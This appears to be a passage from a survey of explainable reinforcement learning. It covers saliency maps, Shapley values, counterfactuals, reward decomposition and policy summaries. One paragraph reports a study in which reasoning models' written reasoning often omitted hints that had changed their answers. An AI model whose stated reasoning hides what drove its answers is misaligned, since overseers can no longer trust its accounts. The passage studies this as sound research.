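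The third claim was that the Amidar agent recognises nearby enemies and so avoids them. It was based on enemies seeming more salient when they were close. In the object-based maps, saliency had no consistent relation to distance. In the blur maps, it was weakly related to distance in the expected direction for all five enemies, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, but this relation mostly disappeared when the experimenters moved the enemies. Someone who relied only on the blur-map correlations could have reported statistically significant evidence for a claim that the experiment did not support.

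The Breakout agent may have learned to use a hole in one particular part of the wall. The saliency map would then be accurate, and the mistake would be calling what it marks "a tunnel". I think this is a fair reading, but it doesn't make the original claim right, because an agent that exploits only one spot will fail when the hole is elsewhere. The map looks the same whether the agent has learned to use tunnels in general or only a hole in that spot, so researchers can tell the two apart only by moving the wall.

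*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives a similar example from Pong. Maps of trained agents marked the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agents aimed the ball past the opponent. The agents easily beat the opponent in the normal game, but could no longer return the ball when the experimenters hid the opponent. They had probably learned to infer the ball's position from the opponent's paddle, which tends to follow the ball.

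### Whether the maps match the network

Atrey and colleagues tested what people conclude from saliency maps, while *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) tested the maps themselves. It used DQN agents for four games and 1,000 states from each game.

Their first test, a sanity check taken from research on image classifiers, replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a lot. Most of the five methods passed, but the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues changed little when the output layer was randomized, although that layer affects the choice of action most directly. Using black patches instead of blur made little difference. Scoring only the chosen action instead of all actions largely solved the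 problem, which supports Puri and colleagues' criticism of the older score.

The second test measures fidelity. It starts with a completely hidden image and uncovers the pixels in order of saliency, about 1.2% at a time. If the map is right, the output for the original action should recover quickly. Huber and colleagues measured both the Q-value, which mostly reflects how good the situation is, and the advantage, which concerns the choice of action. They hid pixels either with black or with random noise. These are the average results for Pac-Man, where higher is better:

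| Output and hiding method | Black patches (occlusion) | Blur | SARFA | Random masks (RISE) | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Q-value, noise | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, noise | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

SARFA scored best for the advantage when the pixels were covered with black, but worse than a random map when they were covered with noise. When Huber and colleagues gave SARFA a noise-based perturbation, it did well in the noise test for Pac-Man but fell to about the level of a random map in the black test. The results varied widely from state to state, so small differences in the table mean little.

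A perturbation map shows how sensitive the agent is to one kind of change. Which pixels matter depends on what replaces them and which output is measured. The same problem arises with image classifiers. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, notes that fidelity tests depend on the size of the altered areas, what replaces them and whether one measures confidence in the predicted class or the correct one.

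Nobody has an independent record of why a trained agent acted, so researchers can't directly check which saliency map is right. Maier and colleagues want to make such checks possible on a different system, the Atari console. They rebuilt it as a program that gradient methods can analyse, and the program reproduces 64 games exactly. Because every step of the console is known, a researcher can check whether a method correctly traces a change on the screen to the joystick, for example. So far Maier and colleagues have shown only that such tests are feasible, and the tests would not cover the agents that play on the console.

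*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) had more discouraging results. It tested whether participants could work out which of four goals an agent was pursuing, such as surviving or deliberately losing a life. With SARFA maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, people most often thought that the agent trained to lose a life was trying to eat dots. This is a demanding test for SARFA, which explains single actions, but people do use saliency maps to infer an agent's overall goal.

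### Saliency as a source of hypotheses

The usual reply to these criticisms is that saliency maps are meant to suggest hypotheses, not prove them. Atrey and colleagues themselves recommend using them this way. The Ms. Pac-Man agents are a good example, because the maps led the researchers to examine the reward function, where they could confirm the problem without the maps.

The reply is convincing if someone then tests the hypothesis, but many papers don't. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) interprets high saliency on an aircraft's target as evidence of the agent's "precision and intent". The study also examines the aircraft's path and divides the reward into components, but an agent could respond strongly to the target's position for many reasons. In *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019), a Grad-CAM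 map for Pong marked everything except the ball, and the paper suggests that this might still indicate some pattern. If this map counts as a possible insight, it is unclear what would count as a failure.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to make saliency maps more systematic by measuring how saliency develops during training. These measurements are easier to compare and to contradict than impressions from a few frames, but any fault in the maps also affects the measurements.

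Using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses also has risks. The chess players did worse with poor maps than with none, and a poor map could likewise lead an engineer to spend days on the wrong fault. A dark area is especially risky to interpret because it doesn't prove that the agent ignores what is there. The same information may be available elsewhere in the image or in the agent's memory.

A perturbation map comes from a small experiment that measures how much blurring particular pixels changes a particular output. That measurement is sound, but problems arise when someone uses it to draw conclusions about objects and plans. If the map of the robot's crossing marks the car, the engineer can rerun the scene in a simulator without the car, with the car on the other side, and with a bicycle in its place. It would also be sensible to change something the map leaves dark, such as the lane markings.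 Even if the map marked the car brightly, the car was probably not the reason the robot went forward if it does so in every version.

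## Explaining a single decision: feature scores, counterfactuals, rewards and expected outcomes

Many agents work from a short list of named features instead of pixels. The delivery robot, for example, might receive the distance to the nearest car and its own battery charge. An explanation of one decision can then score each feature, much as a saliency map scores areas of an image. It can also describe a slightly different state in which the agent would have acted differently, or the rewards and events the agent expects.

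### Scores for named features

Suppose the robot waits at a kerb and its policy gives "forward" a probability of 0.9. An engineer wants to know how much the distance to the next car and the battery charge contributed to that probability.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced for classifiers in 2016, makes many variants of the input and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple formula, usually linear, to these outputs, giving more weight to variants that resemble the original. Its coefficients are the feature scores. The formula is a surrogate model that only needs to be accurate near one state.

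Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, use the Shapley value, which can divide credit among a team of robots, to divide the probability of an action among the features. The calculation needs the output for every combination of known and unknown features:

| Known features | Probability of going forward |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
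| Distance only | 0.6 |
| Battery only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

If the distance becomes known first, it raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, a gain of 0.4. If the battery charge comes first, the distance then raises it from 0.3 to 0.9, a gain of 0.6. The Shapley value is the average over all orders, so the distance gets 0.5. The battery's gains are 0.3 and 0.1, so it gets 0.2. For a set F of n features, the value of feature i is

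φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)],

where the sum runs over all subsets C of F that don't contain i, and v(C) is the output when only the features in C are known. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in C come before i.

The two scores add up to 0.7, the full difference between 0.2 and 0.9. Shapley values always add up to the full difference. They also give identical scores to features with identical effects and 0 to a feature without any effect, and the scores for a mixture of two policies are the same mixture of their scores. No other way of dividing the difference meets all four conditions.

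LIME's scores can differ because they depend on how much weight each variant gets, which the engineer sets by choosing the size of the neighbourhood. With equal weights on the four outputs in the table, LIME's formula also has coefficients of 0.5 and 0.2, but it predicts 0.85 instead of 0.9 when both features are known. If the variant with neither feature gets almost no weight, the coefficients become 0.6 and 0.3.

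Shapley values avoid this choice, but someone who sees only the scores can't tell that the two features work together. Alone, the features would raise the probability by 0.4 and 0.1, but together they raise it by 0.7. The method adds half of the extra 0.2 to each feature's score.

### Filling in the unknown features

A trained network needs a value for every input, so even a feature treated as "unknown" must be given some value. SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values, takes these values from other states and assumes that features are independent, which can produce impossible inputs. For example, if the robot received both a car's distance and its apparent size, SHAP might test a car that is one metre away but looks tiny.

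Beechey and colleagues instead average over states that the agent visits and match the known features. All of these states can occur, but a feature that the agent doesn't use can now receive credit. In their example, a vehicle follows the arrows on road signs and ignores the distances printed on them. The sign at the first junction on its route shows a right arrow and 10 miles, and the sign at the second shows a left arrow and 2 miles. Either feature identifies the junction, so arrow and distance both score 0.25.

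The score for the distance is correct as a measure of information, which is how Beechey and colleagues defend it. But an engineer would be wrong to conclude from it that the vehicle uses the distance. Independent filling has an advantage for finding out what the network uses, because it always gives unused features a score of 0.

### The choice, its result and the forecast

Most earlier researchers applied SHAP to an agent's policy or value function without working out what the scores would mean. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) showed that applying it to the policy explains something different from applying it to the value function, and that neither explains how features affect the agent's performance. Their later framework therefore has separate scores for behaviour, outcomes and predictions.

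The road signs illustrate the difference. Each move costs 1 and reaching the destination earns 10. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes, so the return is 8 either way. At the second, the correct turn yields 9 and the wrong one −1, so a random guess yields 4 on average. The arrow then gets these scores:

| What the score explains | First junction | Second junction |
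|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome (return the vehicle achieves) | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction (estimate of the return) | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The arrow at the first junction affects where the vehicle turns but not how well it performs. The arrow's prediction score is negative because it shows that the vehicle is at the first junction, where the expected return is 8, below the average of 8.5 for the two junctions.

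In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its value function gives 0 for every position and all prediction scores are 0, even for two opposing marks that force the agent to block a line. The outcome scores are highest for these two marks, because the agent might lose if it couldn't see them. Someone who applied SHAP to the value function to explain the move would conclude that nothing on the board mattered.

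Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values don't reveal causal mechanisms or the reasoning inside an agent. They also report that in their 2023 paper they accidentally swapped the contributions of the x and y coordinates in a taxi task, then interpreted the swapped numbers. They still consider that discussion partly right, but the mistake shows how easily people can find a plausible explanation for incorrect scores.

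Beechey and colleagues prove that the behaviour scores always average 0 across states if each state is weighted by how often the agent visits it. The scores measure departures from the agent's average behaviour, and these cancel out, so this average can't explain the policy as a whole. Outcome scores don't have to cancel, but it is unclear what their average would mean.

The amount of computation is a more practical problem, because each additional feature doubles the number of combinations. Two features have four combinations and 21 features have 2,097,152. Beechey and colleagues describe a small version of Minesweeper, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, as close to the limit for exact calculation.

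Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to estimate the output when some features are hidden and another to predict the Shapley values themselves. After training, the second network can explain any state without going through the combinations of features. They prove that the predictions would be exact if the networks were flexible enough and training found the best solution. Real training doesn't guarantee this, so an engineer should compare some predictions with exact values in a task small enough to compute them.

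### What would have changed the decision

The engineer can use a counterfactual explanation to find out how far away the car would have to be for the robot to act differently, which a score of 0.5 for distance doesn't show. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for generating counterfactual states for Atari games. In one of its examples from Space Invaders, the agent moves left and shoots, but it would move right if one particular enemy were missing.

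For an image, the smallest change that alters the action may be a scatter of meaningless pixels. Olson and colleagues therefore train a network to draw realistic game frames:

1. An encoder compresses the original frame into a description. Its training removes information that would reveal which action the agent prefers.
2. A generator learns to redraw the frame from this description and the agent's action probabilities. It has to use the probabilities to fill in what the description lacks.
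3. To explain a frame, the method searches for a small change in the agent's internal representation that makes the desired action the preferred one.
4. The generator draws the frame again with the new action probabilities.

The search is over the agent's internal representation, so the agent might not choose the new action if it saw the new picture. Feeding the picture to the agent would show whether it does.

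The pictures are fairly realistic. On a scale from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real), people rated them 4.00 on average, compared with 4.97 for real frames and 1.93 for pictures from a reduced version of the method. But one picture from Seaquest contained two submarines, which never happens in the game.

*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* describes GANterfactual-RL as treating the task as translation. The method groups frames by the action the agent chooses in them and trains a generator to turn a frame from one group into a similar frame from another. A second network is trained to distinguish real frames from generated ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic images. Unlike Olson and colleagues' method, GANterfactual-RL doesn't need access to the agent's internals.

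To test whether counterfactual states help people, Olson and colleagues trained two Space Invaders agents with nearly equal scores, one of which could not see its own ship. Sixty non-experts in machine learning watched both agents play and tried to identify the faulty one. They then studied 20 frames with explanations and answered again. Half saw generated counterfactual states, while the rest saw real frames, which the researchers found by searching 25 million frames for the closest match in which the agent acted differently.

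Both groups became significantly better at identifying the faulty agent, and Olson and colleagues conclude that the generated pictures worked better than the real frames. The ship never moved in the generated pictures for the faulty agent, which was a good clue.

This is stronger evidence than satisfaction ratings, because the question had a known answer and the videos alone did not reveal it. However, Olson and colleagues adjusted a setting of their method for the faulty agent so that its pictures would change visibly. An engineer examining an unknown agent would have to choose that setting without knowing what the fault looks like. Participants also saw a tally of their earlier answers before they decided.

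### Could the robot have got there?

*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* lists seven properties of a good counterfactual, which researchers originally proposed for classifiers:

| Property | What it would require for the robot |
|---|---|
| Validity | The robot really acts differently in the changed state |
| Proximity | The changed state resembles the original |
| Sparsity | Only a few features change |
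| Actionability | The changes are ones that someone could make |
| Closeness to real data | Such scenes occur in practice |
| Causality | Features change consistently, such as a car's speed and its braking distance |
| Recourse | A series of actions leads from the original state to the changed one |

Some of these requirements conflict. If the car drives more slowly, its braking distance has to change too, so respecting causality makes the counterfactual less sparse.

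For agents, the most important objection is that two states can have similar features but be many steps apart. Suppose the robot would turn left if it carried no parcel. This counterfactual changes one feature, but to reach that state the robot would have to deliver the parcel, which might take two hundred steps. Turning around changes almost every pixel in the robot's camera image but takes only a step or two. According to the survey, neither Olson and colleagues' method nor GANterfactual-RL takes this into account.

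The right measure of distance depends on the question. An engineer who wants to know whether the parcel affects the robot's choice doesn't need a route from one state to the other, but someone who asks what the robot should have done differently needs a state it could have reached.

The survey also calls for counterfactuals that change more than the visible scene, such as the agent's goal. For example, a passenger in a driverless taxi may wonder why it is taking a detour. A helpful explanation could be that the taxi is collecting another passenger and would otherwise have taken the direct route on the same streets. Such explanations require an agent that represents its goals separately, which most agents don't. Saulières notes that counterfactual methods of any kind are still under-represented in XRL.

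### Comparing the rewards of two actions

When the robot goes forward in state A, its Q-value is 8, compared with 6 for turning left. Reward decomposition shows what lies behind the two totals. Juozapaitis and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, use it to explain why an agent prefers one action to another. Suppose the robot's designer wrote the reward as the sum of three terms, for delivery, energy and safety:

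| Type of reward | Forward | Left | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 12 | 7 | +5 |
| Energy | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Safety | −3 | +1 | −4 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | +2 |

The last column gives the reward difference explanation, Δ_c = Q_c(s, forward) − Q_c(s, left), for each type of reward c. Going forward is better for delivery and energy but worse for safety, and the advantages outweigh the disadvantage by 2.

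With three types of reward, people can read the whole column, but with twenty they would need a selection. The minimal sufficient explanation makes one by adding up the disadvantages of the chosen action, which here come to 4, and finding the smallest set of advantages with a larger sum. The delivery alone is enough, because it contributes 5. The explanation is therefore that the robot goes forward for the sake of the delivery, despite the loss of safety. It leaves out the energy saved, which is also an advantage but isn't needed to justify the choice.

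If the loss of safety were 5.5, going forward would still be better by 0.5. But the 5 points for delivery would no longer outweigh the loss on their own, so the explanation would also have to include the 1 point for energy, which brings the total to 6.

The columns add up only if all the partial Q-values refer to the same policy. During training, each one is therefore updated using its own type of reward but the next action that is best overall. If each were updated using the next action that is best for its own reward, the safety value might be based on the robot waiting at the next kerb and the delivery value on it continuing. Their sum would then combine two actions that the robot can't take at the same time.

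An advantage of this method is that the agent chooses its actions by the same sum that the explanation shows, whereas a surrogate tree has no such link to the network it imitates. But the column can't show a risk that the reward leaves out, such as the one to cyclists. The explanation also doesn't show what in the scene caused the −3 for safety, which is a reason to combine this method with others. Septon and colleagues add it to policy summaries. Saulières describes work by Rietz and colleagues that adds it to a hierarchical agent, so that people can see both the current subtask and the reasons for an action.

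### Reward bars and saliency maps in a user study

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson and colleagues (2019) tested saliency maps and rewards as explanations with 124 non-experts, and found that two kinds of explanation worked better than one. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game and saw saliency maps, bars for the different types of reward, both or neither.

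Only the group with both described the agent's decision-making significantly better than the group with neither, and in some situations that group predicted the agent's next action worse than all the others. The bars alone did not produce a clear improvement, so the study only weakly supports the view that laypeople benefit from reward-based explanations.

Describing how an agent decides is evidently a different skill from predicting what it will do. Olson and colleagues chose not to ask for predictions because, in a later study by Anderson's group, people given explanations sometimes predicted worse than random guessing. Successful agents can play in ways people find unintuitive, so someone might correctly understand that an agent values safety and still not guess which odd manoeuvre it rates as safe.

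### What the agent expects to happen

The 12 points for delivery don't reveal when the robot expects to arrive or by which route. Several methods try to recover these expectations.

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers et al., 2024) splits the Q-value by time. Its network predicts the reward for each of the next few steps and combines all later rewards into one final number. For the robot, a Q-value of 7.29 could come from a single reward of 10 three steps ahead or from many small rewards along the way, and the list of predicted rewards shows which the agent expects. Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents to produce such lists with little effect on their performance.

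*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau et al., 2020) records expected events instead of expected rewards. As the agent learns its Q-values, it also learns a "belief map" of the discounted number of times it expects to visit each state and take each action there. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding up the results gives the Q-value.

Suppose the robot estimates that going forward has a 95% chance of taking it to the far kerb in the next step and a 5% chance of causing a collision, and that the episode then ends. With γ = 0.9, the entries are 0.855 for the kerb and 0.045 for the collision. If the reward is 10 for reaching the kerb and −20 for a collision, the Q-value is 0.855 × 10 − 0.045 × 20 = 7.65.

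The calculation can't be reversed, because a certain reward of 8.5 in the next step would also be worth 0.9 × 8.5 = 7.65, without any risk of a collision. Yau and colleagues therefore argue that nobody can reconstruct an agent's expected future from its Q-values alone, and that the agent has to learn the map during training. They demonstrated this in small tasks such as blackjack and balancing a pole. With camera images, a map of every possible state would be far too large unless the states were grouped first.

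Madumal and colleagues' causal graphs, such as the one used to explain why the StarCraft agent built no barracks, describe why one event leads to another. In a study with 120 participants, those who received explanations based on these graphs predicted the agent's actions better, and were more satisfied with the explanations, than those who received simpler ones. But Gozlan and Goldman (2026) point out in *SPOTting the Future* that the method assumes someone supplies the graph. If the graph lacks a connection, the explanation will lack it too, however much training data is available.

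### Trying out the next few steps

Gozlan and Goldman avoid both the graph and special training by running the trained agent in a simulator. Their method, SPOT (Sampling Policy Observation Tree), draws 100 actions from the agent's policy in the current state and simulates each distinct action once. It then repeats this in the resulting states, up to three steps deep. The tree shows how often the policy picks each action and how rewards, estimated values and other quantities change along each branch.

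They demonstrate SPOT with an agent that controls traffic lights at a simulated crossing. The agent receives 21 numbers about traffic near the stop lines and acts every five seconds, so the tree covers about the next 15 seconds. In the test, a stationary car blocked one lane beyond the sensors' range, and a queue built up there while the agent's input looked normal.

SHAP showed which inputs had led to the agent's choice of signal but nothing about the queue. SPOT compared the agent's most likely path with the best-supported alternative. Two decisions after the lane was blocked, SPOT recommended that the human operator intervene and choose another signal. Fifty decisions later, with the lane still blocked, it recommended trusting the agent.

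This is a good example of what a score for the current input can miss, but the comparison favors SPOT, which had a simulator. The branches presumably contained the stationary car, since they showed its effects. In a real city, a simulator that relied on the same sensors wouldn't include the car either. Gozlan and Goldman also don't report whether following the advice shortened waiting times, and they haven't yet carried out user studies.

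The tree can also misrepresent an agent that doesn't choose at random. For agents with Q-values, SPOT converts the values into probabilities with a softmax. The robot in state B has values of 8, 7.5 and 7, which become 51%, 31% and 19%. About half of the samples would show it turning left or stopping, although it always goes forward. In state A, the probability of "forward" would be 88%. Multiplying all rewards by ten would change these percentages but not the robot's behavior.

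### Explanations in words

Finally, SPOT turns its tree into a short text with the label TRUST, WATCH or INTERVENE. It uses fixed rules to decide which changes count as large and to add up the evidence for each path. The rules may be crude, but anyone can trace a sentence in the text back to the numbers that produced it.

Ehsan and colleagues (2018), in *Rationalization*, recorded people thinking aloud while playing Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road. They then trained a translation network to turn a state and an action into the kind of remark a player would make. People found the resulting sentences more satisfying than other kinds of explanation. The researchers' stated aim is to explain the behaviour as if a person had performed it.

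Milani and colleagues warn that such sentences may be no more than plausible, and the two Space Invaders agents, one of which couldn't see its own ship, show why. In many frames, both agents would choose the same action. A system that receives only the frame and the action can't tell them apart, so it would produce the same explanations for both. "I moved because my ship was in danger" can't be true of the agent that couldn't see its ship, though it might be true of the other. Better writing wouldn't solve this, because the input lacks the necessary information.

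Large language models write more fluently than Ehsan and colleagues' network, which makes the problem harder to notice. One remedy is to give the language model evidence about the particular agent. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fit a readable surrogate to the agent's observed behaviour near the state in question, then have a language model put it into words. In their user study, these explanations helped people predict the agent's actions. The text can still be wrong, because the surrogate may not match the agent and the language model may not describe the surrogate accurately.

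A language model has fewer opportunities to introduce false information if it only helps people choose an explanation method, as in *Explanation Navigator* (2026), because the content of the answer then comes from that method.

An agent that is itself a language model can write down its reasoning before it answers, but that reasoning may be incomplete. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding hints to exam questions. In cases where the model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested, the written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. In the rest, it left out the hint even though the hint had evidently influenced the answer. These models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones, but the same test can be used on them.

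Readers can't tell whether a plausible explanation is true just by reading it, but experiments can expose false ones. An engineer can test the sentence "I went forward to get out of the car's way" with the same simulator reruns used to test a saliency map. The engineer could also have the system explain a second robot that goes forward in the same scene for a known, different reason, such as a marker planted on the road. If the system produces the same sentence about the car for both robots, the sentence is not evidence of why either robot moved.

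## Showing how an agent behaves overall: summaries, critical states and state graphs

The city official who has to approve a hundred delivery robots can't study them one decision at a time, because a single delivery may involve hundreds of decisions, most of them routine, such as continuing along an empty pavement. To show overall behaviour, researchers either select a few moments for people to watch or merge similar states into a diagram that fits on a page.

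### How HIGHLIGHTS selects its clips

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, present an algorithm that makes a short video of an agent, much as scouting agencies do for athletes. Scouts often show only a player's successes, whereas this algorithm is supposed to include important moments whether they went well or badly. Its measure of a state's importance, I(s), is the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values, 18 for the robot on the road (state A) and 1 on the quiet pavement (state B). In the experiments, which used the game Ms. Pac-Man, the algorithm worked like this:

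1. Run the agent in a simulator and calculate I(s) at every step.
2. Add the state to the summary if the summary has fewer than five clips, or if the state is more important than the least important one there, which it then replaces.
3. Cut a clip of 40 consecutive states around it, ten of them after the important one, so that viewers see how the agent got there and what happened next.
4. Ignore the following 50 states, so that clips don't overlap.
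5. Stop after 50 simulated games.

The resulting video can be repetitive. If the five most important states all show a car approaching the robot, the official learns nothing about cyclists. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state only with the most similar state already in the summary, and replaces that one if the new state is more important. Suppose the least important state in the summary shows a cyclist and has an importance of 12. Under the original rule, any car state with an importance of 13 could replace it, whereas HIGHLIGHTS-DIV can replace it only with a more important state that resembles it.

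This preserves existing variety but doesn't actively add more. If car scenes fill all five places early on, the cyclist scene gets in only if it outranks the car scene most similar to it.

### What makes a state important

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if acting at random there would be much worse than acting well. They subtract the average Q-value of all actions from the highest one and compare the result with a threshold t:

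max Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σ Q(s, a) > t,

where |A| is the number of actions. For the robot on the road, the average is (8 + 6 − 10) / 3 = 1.33, so the gap is 6.67. On the pavement, the average is 7.5 and the gap 0.5.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, subtract the second-highest Q-value instead. The three measures can rank states differently. Suppose the robot is also sometimes on a narrow ramp (state C), where going forward is worth 8 and the other two actions are worth 2 each:

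| Measure | A (road) | B (pavement) | C (ramp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minus lowest | 18 | 1 | 6 |
| Highest minus average | 6.67 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Highest minus second-highest | 2 | 0.5 | 6 |

The first two measures rank the road highest because stopping there would be a disaster. The third ranks the ramp highest because the robot has no good alternative there, whereas turning left is a good alternative on the road.

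The best measure depends partly on the available actions. The Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, including redundant diagonal moves that agents often ignore and always rate low. With the first measure, these moves could make almost any state look important, so the third is more suitable. But the third measure fails if two good actions have the same effect, because their Q-values should then be equal, making the gap 0 even when the agent is in front of a car.

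Huang and colleagues also offer a definition that doesn't need Q-values, in which a state is critical if the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability across actions, is low. If the robot goes forward with a probability of 97% and left with 3%, the entropy is 0.13, compared with 1.10 if all three actions are equally likely. An agent that picks a single action with certainty in each state has an entropy of 0 everywhere, so every state would be critical. Huang and colleagues therefore train agents to act as randomly as they can without losing much reward. Even then, they found the Q-value definition more reliable, because an agent can exploit quirks of its environment to raise its entropy.

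All these measures rely on what the agent has learned. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may not give high importance to states that people would consider important, and suggest combining the values of several agents. That wouldn't help if all the agents learned from the same flawed reward. If the reward leaves out how often cyclists have to brake, a near miss with a cyclist may have a gap close to 0 and never appear in a summary.

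*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Sequeira and Gervasio, proposes other criteria for selecting states. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* lists several: how often the agent visits a state, how confident it is there, and whether the state's value is higher or lower than the values of the states around it. States where the agent is indecisive may reveal limitations that selecting by importance could miss.

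A method can also generate states instead of selecting them. Saulières describes one by Rupprecht and colleagues that generates states to suit an objective the user chooses. An engineer could ask for scenes in which the robot gives "stop" a very high value and check whether stopping makes sense in them.

### Learning which moments decide an episode

A gap between Q-values shows how much expected reward the agent would lose by taking one different action, but not which moments decided a particular delivery. EDGE searches recorded episodes for these moments. A recurrent network condenses each step, together with what came before it, into a short list of numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs have similar outputs, relates these steps to one another and to other episodes. A linear formula combines the results to predict the final reward, and its weights indicate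 which steps mattered most for the prediction.

EDGE needs no Q-values, but it may mark a step that predicts the result without causing it. For example, if deliveries tend to fail in heavy rain and the robot switches on its lights when it rains, the model may mark the moment the lights come on.

StateMask instead intervenes in the episode with a second network, the mask network, which outputs 0 to leave the agent's action alone or 1 to replace it with a random one. *RICE* (2024) simplifies the training of this network by adding a small bonus to the task's usual reward whenever the network outputs 1, so that ordinary PPO can train it. The importance of a state is the probability that the network outputs 0 there.

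Suppose the bonus is 1. Replacing the robot's action on the pavement loses 0.5 on average, so the bonus outweighs the loss. On the road, the loss would be 6.67, far more than the bonus. These losses equal Huang and colleagues' gaps, because both compare the best action with a random one. But the mask network is also exposed to several random actions in a row. Twenty random moves on the pavement might take the robot into the road, even though one does little harm.

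The simplified training can hide faults. If the robot's action in some state is worse than a random one, the mask network gets more reward by replacing it, so the state counts as unimportant even though the engineer needs to see it.

Jacq and colleagues' Lazy-MDPs train the agent itself to make a similar trade-off. The agent can choose a "lazy" action, which leaves the decision to a default policy, such as one that acts at random. It receives a small penalty only when it chooses an action for itself. If the penalty is 1 and the Q-values stay as they are, the robot will take control on the road and be lazy on the pavement. The important states are those in which it takes control.

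The default could also be an older controller, and the method would then show where the new robot has to act differently from that controller to do better. But the method produces a new agent, so it can't explain a robot that a company has already trained.

Critical states can also guide further training. *RICE* uses the mask network to find the most important state in an episode, then starts some training episodes from such states and others from the usual starting point. The robot would begin some runs in the middle of the road with a car approaching, instead of travelling for several minutes to get there. The robot would experience more varied states this way, but the method requires a simulator that can start from the chosen states.

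If retraining from the marked states improves the agent more than retraining from random ones, that is indirect evidence that the marks are useful. It doesn't prove that they explain the agent's old behaviour, because practising a difficult crossing may help even if that crossing didn't determine how earlier deliveries turned out.

### Merging states into a graph

Clips suit agents that people can watch. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* considers them inappropriate for personal assistants, for example. Even for a robot, clips don't show how one situation leads to another. An abstract policy graph shows these transitions. To build one, an engineer groups states in which the agent behaves similarly, draws a node for each group, and counts how often the agent moves from one group to another.

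Suppose the robot was at a kerb in 100 recorded steps, then drove onto the road 70 times and waited 30 times. The graph has an arrow marked 70% from "kerb" to "road" and one marked 30% from "kerb" back to itself. The graph can show the order of events (parcel, kerb, road, door), which a decision tree doesn't show.

The percentages are averages, though. The robot may always wait when a car is near and never wait otherwise. Splitting the node into "kerb, car near" and "kerb, no car" would then replace the 30% with a clear rule. Each split makes the graph more accurate but also larger.

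A graph can even contain routes that the agent never takes. Suppose the robot uses ramps only on its way to offices and rings doorbells only at houses, and both routes pass through a node called "pavement". The graph then includes a path from the ramp to the doorbell, because a node doesn't record how the robot got there.

Koul and colleagues extract a finite state machine from the recurrent network of an agent with memory. The network's memory is a long list of numbers that can take countless values, so they train small additional networks to compress the memory and the observations into codes with only a few possible values. They insert these networks into the agent and fine-tune it if its performance has dropped. They then run the agent, record which memory code follows which after each observation, and merge codes that have the same effect. One perfect Pong policy needed only three memory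 states and ten kinds of observation.

A state machine shows how an agent uses its memory, which clips and saliency maps can't show directly. If the delivery robot carries its parcel in a closed box, its camera images show the same pavement before and after the delivery, and only the memory state determines whether it turns towards the customer or back to the depot. But the states are unlabelled, so someone has to compare the scenes in which each occurs to work out what it represents. If the compression changed the agent's behaviour, the machine describes the converted agent rather than the original.

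### What people learn from summaries

Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS with three Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average, but the videos did not show the score. Forty participants watched two agents at a time and chose which one should play on their behalf, with a ten-cent bonus for each correct choice. They made these choices using HIGHLIGHTS videos, random clips, and clips from the beginning of play.

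People's odds of choosing correctly were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. If 60% of people chose correctly with random clips, for example, odds 2.4 times as high would mean that about 78% did with HIGHLIGHTS. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early in the game.

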